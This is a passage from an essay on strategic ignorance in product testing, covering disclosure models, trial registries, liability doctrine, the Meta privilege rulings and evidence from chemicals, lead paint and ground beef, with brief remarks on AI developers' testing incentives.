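Regulators may find it easier to make firms announce their tests than to find out the results. A trial registry lists clinical trials when they begin, and a results database holds their findings. *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2009) compares the two using a test with the same three outcomes but no inspections or fines.

A voluntary registry has no effect in their model because companies have no reason to register. If a company registers a trial and then publishes nothing, doctors suspect a bad result, but if it keeps the trial secret, they may believe there was none.

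A compulsory registry reveals every trial, but it also lets a company prove that it has not run one. This makes it safer not to test, because doctors no longer penalize a company for having no results if the registry shows no trial. A company that does run a trial can still conceal a negative result by presenting it as inconclusive.

Adding a results database ends the concealment, even if posting is voluntary. A company with an inconclusive result posts it to show that it is not hiding a negative one. Only companies with negative results then post nothing, so doctors can infer that an unposted result is negative. Everyone learns the outcome of every trial, but companies still run fewer trials than they would without regulation.

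A regime with a results database but no registry encourages the most testing. If doctors expect a company to run a trial but they find no result in the database, they conclude that the result was negative. A company that has not run a trial cannot prove that it hasn't, so it loses as much as it would from a bad result.

For the product that is safe with probability 0.8 and the test that is conclusive half the time, the most a company would pay for a trial is:

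| Regime | Profit of 100 × b | Profit of 100 × b² |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 13.3 | 22.2 |
| Compulsory registry | 0 | 2.7 |
| Compulsory registry and results database | 0 | 8.0 |
| Results database alone | 80 | 72 |

The first and last rows assume that doctors expect a trial. With a registry, companies run trials only if profit rises faster and faster with perceived quality, as in the right-hand column. Dahm and colleagues think this fits the drug industry, where, by one estimate, the most successful tenth of new drugs accounted for 52 percent of the total value.

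The case for a database alone depends on very well-informed readers. To know when to be suspicious, a doctor has to work out whether a trial would have been profitable for the company. A committee reviewing a drug might manage this, but a busy clinician probably would not. If doctors never suspect a trial they haven't heard about, companies ignore the database and publish only good results. The value of a trial is then 8.0 in the left-hand column and 14.4 in the right-hand one, the same as without regulation. Receivers in the laboratory disclosure game trusted silence too much, so relying on the database alone is risky.

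With such readers, the registry and database make companies reveal all their results instead of only the good news, but companies then run fewer trials. Dahm and colleagues lean toward the registry and database, with reservations. Companies mostly drop trials of drugs that doctors already think are very likely to be good or very likely to be bad, and continue to test the drugs about which there is most doubt.

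### When hidden testing leaves both sides better off

In these models the company cares only about what others think of its product. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) instead considers a company that would itself want to withdraw a product it knew to be dangerous, perhaps because of liability or reputation. A regulator decides whether the product stays on the market and has a higher safety standard than the company. Tests are free, and the company can keep testing until a deadline. The regulator sees either all the testing or only what the company chooses to disclose.

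A simplified version with one round of testing shows the trade-off. Of 100 products, 80 are safe and 20 are dangerous. Testing would prove 60 of the safe ones safe and 10 of the dangerous ones dangerous. Tests on the remaining 30 products, including 20 safe ones, would be inconclusive. The regulator keeps a product on the market if it is at least 75 percent likely to be safe, while the company would require only 40 percent.

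If testing is observable, the regulator withdraws the 10 products proved dangerous and also the 30 with inconclusive results, which are only 67 percent likely to be safe. The company would withdraw only the first 10. Open testing would remove all 20 dangerous products but also 20 safe ones, and anyone whose standard is below 50 percent would rather keep all 40 on the market. The company therefore doesn't test, and the regulator, who starts out 80 percent confident that each product is safe, leaves all 100 on the market.

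If testing is hidden, the company tests everything, reports the 10 products it has proved dangerous and says nothing about the rest. Of the remaining 90 products, 80 (89 percent) are safe, so the regulator is willing to keep them. This removes 10 dangerous products and no safe ones, an outcome both sides prefer to no testing.

Now suppose the company's standard is 60 percent. The company would test even if the regulator could watch, because it cares enough about removing dangerous products to accept the loss of the 20 safe ones. Hidden testing is then worse for the regulator, since 10 dangerous products with inconclusive results stay on the market. In Herresthal's full model, both sides can strictly gain from hidden testing if and only if the regulator is initially willing to keep the product and the company's standard is far enough below the regulator's that the company would stop testing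 early if watched.

The regulator can do better still by seeing the results some of the time. In the simplified example, the company with a 40 percent standard will test as long as the regulator has at most a one-half chance of seeing everything. A chance of exactly one-half gives the regulator as much oversight as it can get without stopping the testing.

Hidden testing helps here only because the company wants its worst products withdrawn. If it wanted to keep every product, however dangerous, hiding the tests would make no difference to the company or the regulator. Even when their aims partly overlap, the regulator may insist on withdrawing any product for which it sees no evidence, and the company then behaves as it would if the regulator could see its testing.

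Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, reach a stronger conclusion about a firm that wants only a good opinion of its product and for which more detailed evidence costs more. The reader of the firm's disclosures is never worse off when evidence gathering is hidden, and is strictly better off if the firm then gathers any. When outsiders can observe evidence gathering, the firm chooses to learn nothing, and they can see that it is not hiding any results. When they cannot, the firm is too tempted by cheap evidence to gather none. The compulsory registry similarly deters trials because it lets a company show that it ran none.

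### Choosing a test that is easy to pass

A firm also chooses what kind of test to run, and outsiders may not see that choice either. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models a seller who picks one test from a set of possible tests. Any test may fail to produce a result, so a seller's silence could always mean that there is no result to disclose. Disclosure is voluntary, and buyers learn which test the seller used only if the seller discloses the result.

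The seller chooses the test and disclosure policy that make the price of an undisclosed asset as low as possible, which DeMarzo and colleagues call the minimum principle. The seller does this even though it sometimes has to accept that price, because any other choice would give it a reason to switch tests in secret.

Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, and every test gives no result one time in five. The seller can choose a test that shows the asset's exact value or one that shows only a pass or fail. The last column below shows how much of the variation in true value the market price reflects.

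| Test | Price if the seller is silent | Variation reflected in the price |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grade | 41.5 | 62% |
| Pass at 40 or more | 42.2 | 22% |
| Pass at 60 or more | 41.5 | 46% |
| Pass at 80 or more | 45.9 | 53% |

If buyers expect the seller to use the test with a pass mark of 80, they pay 45.9 when the seller reports nothing, and the seller earns 60 on average. A seller who secretly uses the test with a pass mark of 60 will pass 48 percent of the time and sell for 80, the average value of assets that pass. The rest of the time it stays silent and still receives 45.9, because buyers don't know that it switched. Its average earnings rise to 62.3. Buyers anticipate this, so they cannot expect the harder test in equilibrium. The seller cannot gain by switching secretly if buyers already expect the test that leads them to pay the least when it is silent.

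The seller does equally well with the exact grade and the pass mark of 60 because it hides the same results, 20 and 40, under both. Separating an 80 from a 100 does not change the price buyers pay when the seller discloses nothing, so the seller has no strategic reason to pay for it. If the pass/fail test is even slightly cheaper or more likely to give a result, the seller chooses it, and buyers cannot tell an 80 from a 100. Whitmeyer and Zhang also find that when finer evidence costs more, the seller learns only whether the news is good or bad. It has good news certified and keeps bad news to itself.

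DeMarzo and colleagues show that, other things equal, sellers still prefer tests that are more accurate and more likely to give a result, because such tests better separate them from sellers with something to hide. But the pass mark they choose is too low. In the example, a rule against pass marks below 80 would make a pass/fail test more informative, raising the share of variation reflected in prices from 46 to 53 percent. When testing is costly, a somewhat higher minimum mark can also reduce the number of sellers who pay for tests. The pass mark is lowest when tests almost always give a result, because buyers then treat silence as very bad news and sellers want a test that nearly everyone passes.

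If buyers could see which test the seller took even when it stayed silent, every test would bring the same average price of 60. The seller would no longer care which one it took, and it would take none if tests cost anything.

A weak test differs from no test mainly because the reader learns that the firm looked. A reader can suspect a silent firm of hiding a result, but a firm that publishes a pass has met its duty to disclose. The reader still needs to know how hard the test was. In the example, an untested asset is worth 60 on average, one that passes at 40 is worth 70, and one that passes at 80 is worth 90. Buyers in DeMarzo and colleagues' model see the pass mark along with the result, so a weak test cannot fool them. A buyer who hears only that the asset passed, and assumes the mark was 80 when it was 40, pays 20 too much.

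Failing an easy test is much worse news than failing a hard one. An asset that fails at 40 must be worth 20, while one that fails at 80 is worth 40 on average. A firm that has to publish whatever it finds can choose an easy test, which it will rarely fail, but a failure will be very damaging. It can avoid this risk by choosing a test that seldom reaches a conclusion, as an AI evaluation with little elicitation might. After an inconclusive result, a careful reader knows no more than if the firm had not tested, but a registry would still list the test.

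## How liability for what a firm knew rewards not knowing

Liability can give a firm a reason to avoid a test even where no law would make it publish the result. If someone is hurt years later, a lawyer can read the firm's test reports to a jury, and the court can impose a much larger penalty than the firm would suffer from buyers paying less for its product after a bad result.

### What a firm knew, in court

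Most American lawsuits over dangerous products depend in some way on what the maker knew. To prove negligence, the injured person must show that the firm did not take reasonable care, given the dangers it knew about or should have known about. A failure-to-warn claim concerns dangers that the firm knew of, or could have discovered, when it sold the product. Punitive damages, which are added to compensation, usually require proof of worse conduct. In California, for example, a plaintiff can win them by proving that the firm consciously disregarded other people's safety, which is much harder to prove if the firm never noticed the danger.

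Plaintiffs get their evidence through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its employees under oath. An email about a bad test result is potential evidence as soon as someone sends it. Polinsky and Shavell rely on similar powers when they assume that a government can enforce a duty to disclose. A government, unlike a private auditor, can compel testimony and back its subpoenas with criminal penalties, but neither it nor a plaintiff can obtain the results of a test that nobody ran.

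Knowledge also changes what a firm has to do. Under a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, a firm should take a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose a product has a 20 percent chance of having a hidden defect that will do harm of 100, and a redesign costing 30 would prevent that harm. Without a test, the expected harm is only 20, so a reasonable firm can skip the redesign and owes nothing if the harm occurs. If a test finds the defect, the expected harm rises to 100, and the firm must either spend 30 on the redesign or pay damages of 100. On average, the test costs the firm 6 in addition to its price. The test is worth 14 to society, because it gives a 20 percent chance of avoiding harm of 100 at a cost of 30.

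### Legal answers to deliberate ignorance

Courts can treat a firm as if it knew whatever a reasonable investigation would have revealed, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. If the test in the example costs 5, skipping it is unreasonable, and a firm that skips it is liable for the harm. The firm then expects to pay 20 if it skips the test and 11 if it tests and redesigns, so it tests. Firms cannot escape liability by all skipping the same precaution. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner was at fault for having no working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none.

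To hold a firm liable for what it should have known, a court has to decide what a test would have shown when nobody ran it. This is manageable if the scientific literature already described the danger or a competitor had tested for it, but harder for a new product with no settled tests. Constructive knowledge of this kind also does little to support punitive damages, so a firm that chose not to test may still pay less than one that tested, found a danger and sold the product anyway.

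Some courts go further and recognize a duty to test. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held that makers of asbestos insulation had to test their products in proportion to the danger. The evidence suggested that none of them had ever tested how the insulation affected the workers who installed it. But doctors had been writing about asbestos disease for decades, so the worker's lawyers could show what testing would have found. The plaintiff in *Valentine v. Baxter* (1999), a California case about breast implants, could not show this. The court refused to recognize a separate duty to do long-term testing, because linking the failure to test to the injury would have depended on the unknown results of tests that were never done.

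Willful blindness is a narrower doctrine, which treats someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as though they knew it. The Supreme Court set out two requirements in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about a company that copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to search for patents without mentioning the copying. The defendant must believe that the fact very probably exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A firm that puts the chance of a defect at 20 percent does not meet the first requirement, and one that never schedules a test may not meet the second. In a large company, an engineer may suspect a defect while a manager who has never heard of the suspicion cuts the testing budget. The best proof of a suspicion is often a written message, so the doctrine can also discourage employees from writing their suspicions down.

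### Who has to prove the harm

Even a perfect rule about what firms should have known fails if victims cannot show that the product hurt them. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, the law professor Wendy Wagner (1997) argued that victims of toxic chemicals usually cannot show this. Cancer may appear decades after exposure and have several possible causes, but courts still require the victim to produce scientific research showing that the chemical can cause such an injury.

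The manufacturer is usually in the best position to do this research. If it does none, the victim probably has no case, and the government is unlikely to do the research instead. Federal programs had run animal cancer studies on 308 of the 594 substances that agencies had nominated, according to a 1987 count that Wagner cites, and each study took about six to eight years.

Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance." She accepts that science cannot settle some questions at any reasonable cost. To show with 95 percent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would need about six million rodents, half of them as a control group. She objects that victims lose because of both this unavoidable uncertainty and uncertainty that ordinary testing would have removed.

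A manufacturer that tests may be worse off. If it finds a long-term hazard, plaintiffs can use its study as the evidence they lacked. If it tests thoroughly and finds nothing, it is still not reliably protected, because only some courts treat state-of-the-art research as a complete defense to liability for hazards that emerge later. In the redesign example, suppose victims of an untested product can prove their case only half the time. Skipping the test then costs the firm 10 on average, while testing and redesigning costs 11, so the firm prefers not to test.

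A reform meant to help victims could strengthen this incentive. Several scholars had proposed that firms pay damages in proportion to the probability that their product caused an injury. Wagner warned that firms that had done no tests might then be the only ones sure of paying nothing. Wagner (2022) later proposed in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* that liability rules make firms disclose what they know and rigorously investigate what they have deliberately left unknown.

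Wagner limits her argument to harms that appear late and could have other causes. She notes that it may not hold for immediate injuries, or for diseases so rare that they point to a single substance. Her main evidence is that in 1997 no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce. Her theory predicts this, but testing is also expensive and its results can help competitors, so manufacturers might have tested little under any liability rule. She also notes that nobody seemed to have measured how liability affects testing for delayed harms.

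### Negligence and strict liability in the disclosure model

Strict liability makes a firm pay for the harm its product does, no matter how careful it was or what it knew. Polinsky and Shavell added this rule and the negligence rule to their model, in which a firm can pay to learn the harm, h, that its product does to customers. Write x for the firm's spending on care per unit and r(x) for the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. The firm chooses x before it can learn h, so the best level of care is the x that minimizes

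r(x) × E[h] + x.

Under negligence, courts require this level of care, and firms provide it because it is cheaper than paying for accidents. Firms are therefore never liable, and their customers bear any harm that still occurs. The disclosure problem is the same as in the model without liability, with expected harm r(x)h in place of h. The model assumes that the firm cannot adjust its care after a test, so it leaves out the cost of having to fix a defect the test reveals. That cost makes testing under negligence less attractive than Polinsky and Shavell's result suggests.

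Strict liability removes the difference between voluntary and mandatory disclosure. Customers who are sure of full compensation have no reason to care how dangerous the product is, so neither a bad result nor silence affects what they will pay. The test still has some value to the firm, which learns how much it will owe in damages and therefore what price to charge. Customers also benefit from a bad result, even if they never hear about it, because the firm charges more for a more dangerous product and fewer people buy it.

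But strict liability does not guarantee that firms test enough. In Polinsky and Shavell's two numerical examples, the harm is either 4 or 6. When the harm is usually 4, adding strict liability gives the same result as a disclosure mandate did: the test is worth 0.22 to the firm, and welfare is 0.79. When the harm is usually 6, the test is worth 0.175 to the firm and 0.225 to society. The test costs at least 0.2, so no firm runs it, although society would gain if some did.

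A strictly liable firm has a reason to publish even bad results if customers can protect themselves by using the product carefully, because the firm pays for accidents that customers could have prevented. Polinsky and Shavell add that the law would then need to deny compensation to careless customers, because they would otherwise have too little reason to take precautions.

Courts rarely apply strict liability in this pure form. Many American courts and legislatures let a firm defend itself by showing that nobody could have known of the danger when it sold the product, which makes knowledge matter again. Wagner also criticized Shavell's earlier argument that strict liability leads firms to gather the right amount of information. In her view, it wrongly assumed that victims could find evidence of causation outside the firm's own research.

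### Harms too large to pay for, and victims who are not customers

A firm cannot pay more in damages than it has. In Shavell's *The judgment proof problem* (1986), an injurer with $30,000 in assets could cause $100,000 in harm. If it bought full insurance, seven-tenths of the premium would go toward covering the $70,000 it could not have paid itself. Even a cautious injurer may therefore choose to insure for less than the harm it could do.

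Limited assets also reduce what a firm gains from finding out whether its product is defective. The table uses the earlier example of a product with a 20 percent chance of a defect, harm of 100 and a redesign costing 30. It assumes that the firm fixes the defect if it finds it.

| Rule | Firm's average cost if it does not test | Average cost if it tests, before the price of the test | Value of the test to the firm |
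|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, judged on what the firm knew | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| Negligence, judged on what a reasonable test would have found | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| The same, but victims of an untested product win half the time | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Strict liability | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Strict liability, firm can pay at most 50 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

A firm that can pay at most 50 will not buy a test that costs 5, because the test is worth only 4 to the firm, although it is worth 14 to society. The gap grows with the harm. If the defect would cause harm of 10,000, the test would be worth 1,994 to society and still only 4 to the firm. Requate, Friehe and Sengupta (2023) study this combination of unknown risk and limited assets in *Liability and the incentive to improve information about risk*.

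Governments can require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance before they do something dangerous. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such requirements can improve firms' decisions but may also keep out poorer firms whose activities are worthwhile. Compulsory insurance tends to reduce risk if insurers can observe how careful a firm is. By the same reasoning, an insurer that asked to see test results before setting a premium could give the firm a reason to test. Firms may not be able to buy enough insurance to cover the largest harms. Kierans and colleagues point out that American law caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry, but that the cap does not limit the damage an accident could do.

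When a product hurts strangers instead of customers, the market gives the firm little reason to test it. Strict liability would in principle give the firm a reason, by making it compensate the strangers. This works only if they can trace the harm to the firm and a court will hold the firm responsible. Someone hurt in a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used a particular AI model, and the developer can argue that the attacker is to blame. Operators of nuclear plants remain liable for harm that other people cause if the plant's security was inadequate, and Kierans and colleagues want the same principle for AI companies.

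### Keeping findings out of the files

Cigarette makers are the best-known example of firms agreeing to avoid research. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that the major American companies had defrauded the public about the dangers of smoking. She also found that they had informally agreed not to do certain biological research in their own laboratories, an arrangement that industry documents called a "gentleman's agreement." R.J. Reynolds closed its animal research unit in 1970 and dismissed the scientists. Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Germany, where it could do sensitive work farther from American courts.

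The companies already had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, so the agreement did not keep them ignorant. It limited the evidence that existed in American files under their own names. The agreement was also hard to maintain, because a company that secretly did the research might learn to make a less dangerous cigarette. In a 1968 memo, Philip Morris complained that some competitors were expanding their in-house studies despite the agreement.

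Companies can also try to shield an investigation's findings from plaintiffs by involving lawyers. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. The underlying facts are not privileged, but a report that analyzes them may be. For this reason, a company's lawyers often hire the outside investigators after a data breach. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. It found that lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend security improvements and restrict who in the company can see the conclusions. Some lawyers ask for no written report. Interviews cannot show how common each practice is, but they show that efforts to keep evidence from plaintiffs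 can also keep it from the staff who have to prevent the next breach.

Business groups regard much of this kind of advice as routine. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed jointly with the trade association NetChoice, describes how lawyers warn employees that their documents may come out in court. It cites a guide for company lawyers on how to avoid creating "the internal document from hell." Some of the advice makes records more accurate, such as asking employees to label speculation as speculation. But the brief also cites a manual that recommends telling managers to stop writing memos about a dispute.

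### The Meta documents

The Chamber's brief supported Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in the District of Columbia's lawsuit over harm to young users. The District had obtained four internal documents from Meta, which wanted them back because it said they described privileged legal advice. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia rejected that claim in *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated October 23, 2025.

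Meta researchers wrote the messages between November 2022 and July 2023, when the company already faced related lawsuits in federal court. In two of the documents, they relayed lawyers' advice to remove parts of their research that showed Meta knew about teenagers' vulnerability, because government enforcers could use them. A third described efforts by lawyers to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth was about a planned presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Only the third clearly concerns strategic ignorance. Removing findings from a report, as the lawyers advised in the first two, conceals what the researchers have already learned.

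Williams applied the crime-fraud exception, under which privilege does not protect advice that furthers a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability. She said the question of whether Meta had actually done so was not before her. Meta did not dispute in her court that the messages were accurate. It replied publicly that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed," according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

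In January 2026, two California courts refused to apply the crime-fraud exception to the same documents. According to the Chamber's brief, the federal court considered sworn statements from employees and found no showing that Meta had destroyed the underlying research, since versions from before and after the advice still existed. The state court in Los Angeles held that a lawyer's advice about the direction of future research is privileged, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Under this ruling, a company's lawyer can advise it in confidence not to run a study. A plaintiff can tell the jury that the company never ran the study, but cannot see the advice that may explain why.

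Attorney-client privilege still does not cover advice to destroy evidence. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes a June 2026 federal opinion in the same litigation that restates this rule. In a separate dispute, over a slide deck that in-house lawyers had wanted changed, a federal magistrate judge declined to apply the crime-fraud exception but ordered Meta to hand over other versions of the deck (*Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, Daily Journal, 2026).

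The District of Columbia's highest court left Williams's orders in place in July 2026. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026), the court found no "clear and indisputable error," which does not necessarily mean it agreed with her.

Neither these rulings nor the trials have settled whether Meta cut back its research to avoid learning about harm. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. A judge upheld the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and Meta appealed in July 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury's finding concerned how Meta designed its platforms.

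In a larger federal trial that opened in August 2026, states alleged that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to young people. Meta said its safety practices were the best in the industry. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled that Meta could not use privilege broadly to stop a former researcher, Jason Sattizahn, from testifying that its lawyers had interfered with his research. As the Daily Journal reported, she also held that some of the communications were privileged and doubted that the testimony was relevant. Meta settled with 29 states for $17.1 billion on August 26, before a verdict. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day but raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

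### Candor in AI litigation

AI companies have left an unusually large record of their own worries. In *Behind the Curtain*, an Axios column, VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue that the companies that warn most honestly about their products create the most evidence that harm was foreseeable. "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation," they write. They expect companies' top lawyers to push for less candor, though they name no company where this has happened. They also mention that developers could defend themselves by telling juries that they warned about dangers often and worked hard to reduce them.

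Kierans and colleagues argue instead that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's legal liability. Because American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, a developer that follows a voluntary standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, can use its records to show that it took care. They cite Decker and Rauhut's research on nuclear security, which consulted judges, attorneys and insurers and concluded that good records of governance can significantly reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. They also cite findings of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

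The nuclear evidence applies only partly to AI. Regulators require plant operators to do extensive safety analysis, so operators mostly choose how well to document it, whereas an AI developer is often freer to decide whether to test at all. The two positions also concern different kinds of records. A record helps a developer in court if it shows that the developer found a danger and fixed it, but it could support punitive damages if it shows that the developer knew of the danger and released the model anyway. The firm in the redesign example can remove the defect for 30, but an AI developer may have no reliable fix. It must then hold the model back or release it with the evidence on file, and a developer that expects to face this choice has more reason not to test.

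How much ignorance protects a developer also depends on the kind of harm. A conversation log can show what a chatbot told a user who was later hurt, so the victim may not need the developer's tests to prove the connection. Ignorance protects the developer less in that case than it did Wagner's chemical manufacturers, but it offers more protection when a model has helped an unknown attacker.

Many AI developers have published safety frameworks that name the dangers they plan to test for, which chemical manufacturers had not done. If a developer then skips one of those tests, a plaintiff can cite the framework as evidence that the developer considered the test reasonable. To reduce that risk, a lawyer could advise the company to run the test or to write a vaguer framework.

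## Evidence from industries that had to disclose but not to test

Several American laws have made firms or property owners reveal the hazards they know about without making them look for any. If the models are right, some hazards should go undiscovered under such laws. This effect is hard to measure because firms rarely record why they skip a test, and a firm that skips one to save money behaves much like a firm that fears the result. A convincing study would count tests, not just disclosures, and compare firms that must reveal their results with similar firms that do not have to.

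### Industrial chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers most industrial chemicals in the United States. A company that plans to make a new one must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts. The company must submit any test data it has and describe any other health or environmental data it knows of or could reasonably find. The original Act did not require it to run any tests.

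Few companies ran safety tests. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, gives the EPA's estimate that only about 15 percent of notices included health or safety test data. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, reported that 67 percent of notices contained no test data and more than 95 percent had none on harm to wildlife and ecosystems.

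The EPA could order tests only after finding that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies would make it in large quantities and people or the environment would be substantially exposed. It also had to show that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. Without data, the EPA struggled to make this case. By 2005 it had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were on the market when it began its reviews in 1979.

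The EPA mostly predicted a new chemical's toxicity by comparing its molecular structure with those of already tested chemicals. Only about a fifth of notices went on to a detailed review. A company therefore had little to gain from testing a new chemical, just as the firm in the threshold example has little to gain from a test when it already has approval.

This fits the theory of strategic ignorance, but GAO gave a simpler explanation. Some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and could take more than a year. Companies also later made only about half of the roughly 40,000 new chemicals that the EPA had reviewed, so a company that tested before giving notice would often have spent the money on a product it never made.

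These figures are not enough to distinguish the two explanations, because the Act applied to every company and left no comparison group that was free to keep its results private. The 15 percent figure also excludes any later testing. EPA officials told GAO that companies might have studies showing that their chemicals had low toxicity. The EPA wanted to use such studies to improve its predictions, but for chemicals already on the market, the Act's standing duty to report covered only evidence of substantial risk.

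Companies did supply data when the EPA organized a joint effort, a voluntary program that began in the late 1990s. They started providing basic test data on about 2,800 chemicals made or imported in large amounts, but had not agreed to do so for another 300. GAO did not report why. The missing data would be good evidence of strategic ignorance if those 300 were the chemicals that companies most suspected of being harmful.

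Congress amended the Act in 2016. A company may now make a new chemical only after the EPA has formally determined its risk, according to a 2025 GAO review. Previously, the company could go ahead if the EPA took no action during the review period. Missing data can now hold up a product, which gives the company a reason to test even though it must still submit the results. Reviews have been slow in any case, and GAO reported that from 2017 through 2022 the EPA typically finished them within 90 days less than 10 percent of the time.

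### Lead paint in homes

Lead damages children's brains, and American children are exposed to it mainly through old paint. The United States banned lead paint in homes in 1978 but left the existing paint on the walls. Since December 1996, anyone selling or renting out a home built before the ban has had to disclose what the EPA calls "any known information" about lead paint in it and hand over any reports. Sellers don't have to test. Buyers receive a pamphlet about lead and have ten days to arrange their own inspection.

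A seller's incentive to stay ignorant depends on how much bad news lowers the price, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Legacies of Lead* (Irwin 2020) studied a program in which local governments assigned lead-risk levels to neighborhoods, and found that the information lowered the prices of high-risk houses by 7.7 percent. But *Environmental Regulation, Pollution, and Public Health* (Zhao 2017) found no measurable effect of the 1996 disclosure rule on sale prices or rents.

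Zhao used a national survey that returns to about 55,000 homes every two years. The rule covered homes built from 1975 to 1978 but not those built from 1979 to 1982, and the two groups were otherwise very similar. Zhao compared how each group changed after 1996, so any change in the housing market that affected both equally would cancel out.

After the rule took effect, buyers of the older homes became about 35 percent more likely to have them tested for lead paint. They also tested more often for lead in pipes and solder, which the rule did not cover. Families with children under six became about 15 percent less likely to live in the older owner-occupied homes. According to Zhao, *Reducing Environmental Risks by Information Disclosure* (Bae, 2012) also found that the rule led more buyers to test.

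The increase in testing after the duty to disclose took effect is compatible with the theory, which predicts that sellers will avoid testing before they put a home on the market. The survey asked about tests at the time of purchase, so sellers could have tested less while buyers tested more. The rule also combined the duty to disclose with a warning and a right to inspect, either of which could have produced the extra tests. A seller's ignorance does less harm if the buyer knows what to look for, can afford an inspection and has time to arrange one. Zhao found that buyers with higher incomes and more education increased their testing the most.

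The rule may have helped tenants even without testing. In rented homes, lead dust fell after 1996, and children's blood lead levels fell by about 43 percent relative to those of children in the newer homes. Zhao attributes this to landlords taking better care of old paint, which can make a home safer even if no one tests it for lead. The blood and dust measurements come from a separate health survey with less precise information on when homes were built, so the comparison is rougher than the one for buyers' tests.

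The National Association of Realtors' *Environment / Lead Paint* supports disclosure but opposes mandatory lead testing as part of a sale. This position is consistent with sellers preferring not to know, but real estate agents also dislike the cost and delay that testing adds to a sale.

### E. coli in ground beef

The clearest statement of the motive comes from the meat industry. Since 1994, American companies have been barred from selling ground beef that contains a dangerous strain of E. coli. *Trail of E. Coli Shows Flaws in Ground Beef Inspection System* (Moss, 2009), a New York Times investigation, reported that no federal rule at the time required grinders to test their ingredients, mostly trimmings from several slaughterhouses, before mixing them. Testing the trimmings first would show which slaughterhouse sent a contaminated batch, but a grinder that tests only the finished hamburger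 may never find out.

Officials at two large grinding companies told Moss that many big slaughterhouses would sell only to grinders that agreed not to test their shipments. The slaughterhouses feared that a positive test at one grinder would lead to a recall of meat they had sold to others. American Foodservice, which ground 365 million pounds of hamburger a year, had stopped testing trimmings a decade earlier. Its food safety officer, Timothy Biela, said, "If I test and it's positive, I put them in a regulatory situation." Biela would have to tell the government, which would trace the meat to the supplier.

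The grinder in this case might have wanted the information, but its supplier would have borne much of the cost of a bad result and could refuse to sell to it. In the models, a firm weighs the costs and benefits of its own test, whereas here a company with market power could discourage a test that another firm was willing to pay for.

Costco, a retailer that did test trimmings, told Moss that the meat company Tyson would not supply it because of the testing. Tyson replied that it did not and could not prohibit grinders from testing, and that its own tests made a second round unnecessary. *Tyson to let Costco test beef trimmings prior to grinding* (The National Provisioner, 2009) reported that within days of the article, Costco announced that Tyson would sell it trimmings and let it test them before mixing. *Costco Will Be Able to Buy and Test Tyson Trim* (Food Safety News, 2009) attributed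 the change to the publicity. Costco was already paying for its own tests, so the quick agreement suggests that cost had not been the main obstacle between these two companies.

The wider pattern is harder to interpret. In a government survey of more than 2,000 plants after a 2007 outbreak, only 6 percent of grinders said they tested incoming ingredients at least four times a year, and half did not test their finished ground beef. Industry groups said that more testing would burden small processors and duplicate the slaughterhouses' own tests. But those tests varied. A lobbyist for the largest processors told officials that plants with aggressive programs found the bacteria in as much as 1 to 2 percent of their trimmings, while some plants implicated in outbreaks had found none. Those plants may have been unlucky, or may have used tests that were easy to pass.

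Moss's evidence on motive comes from a few people in the industry, and Tyson disputed part of it. A positive test could also set off a recall and an investigation, so slaughterhouses might have discouraged testing even if the results had never become public.

### Clinical trials

The 2007 law requiring companies to post clinical trial results looks like a better test of the theory. Public registries list the trials themselves, so researchers can check whether companies started fewer trials as well as whether they posted more results.

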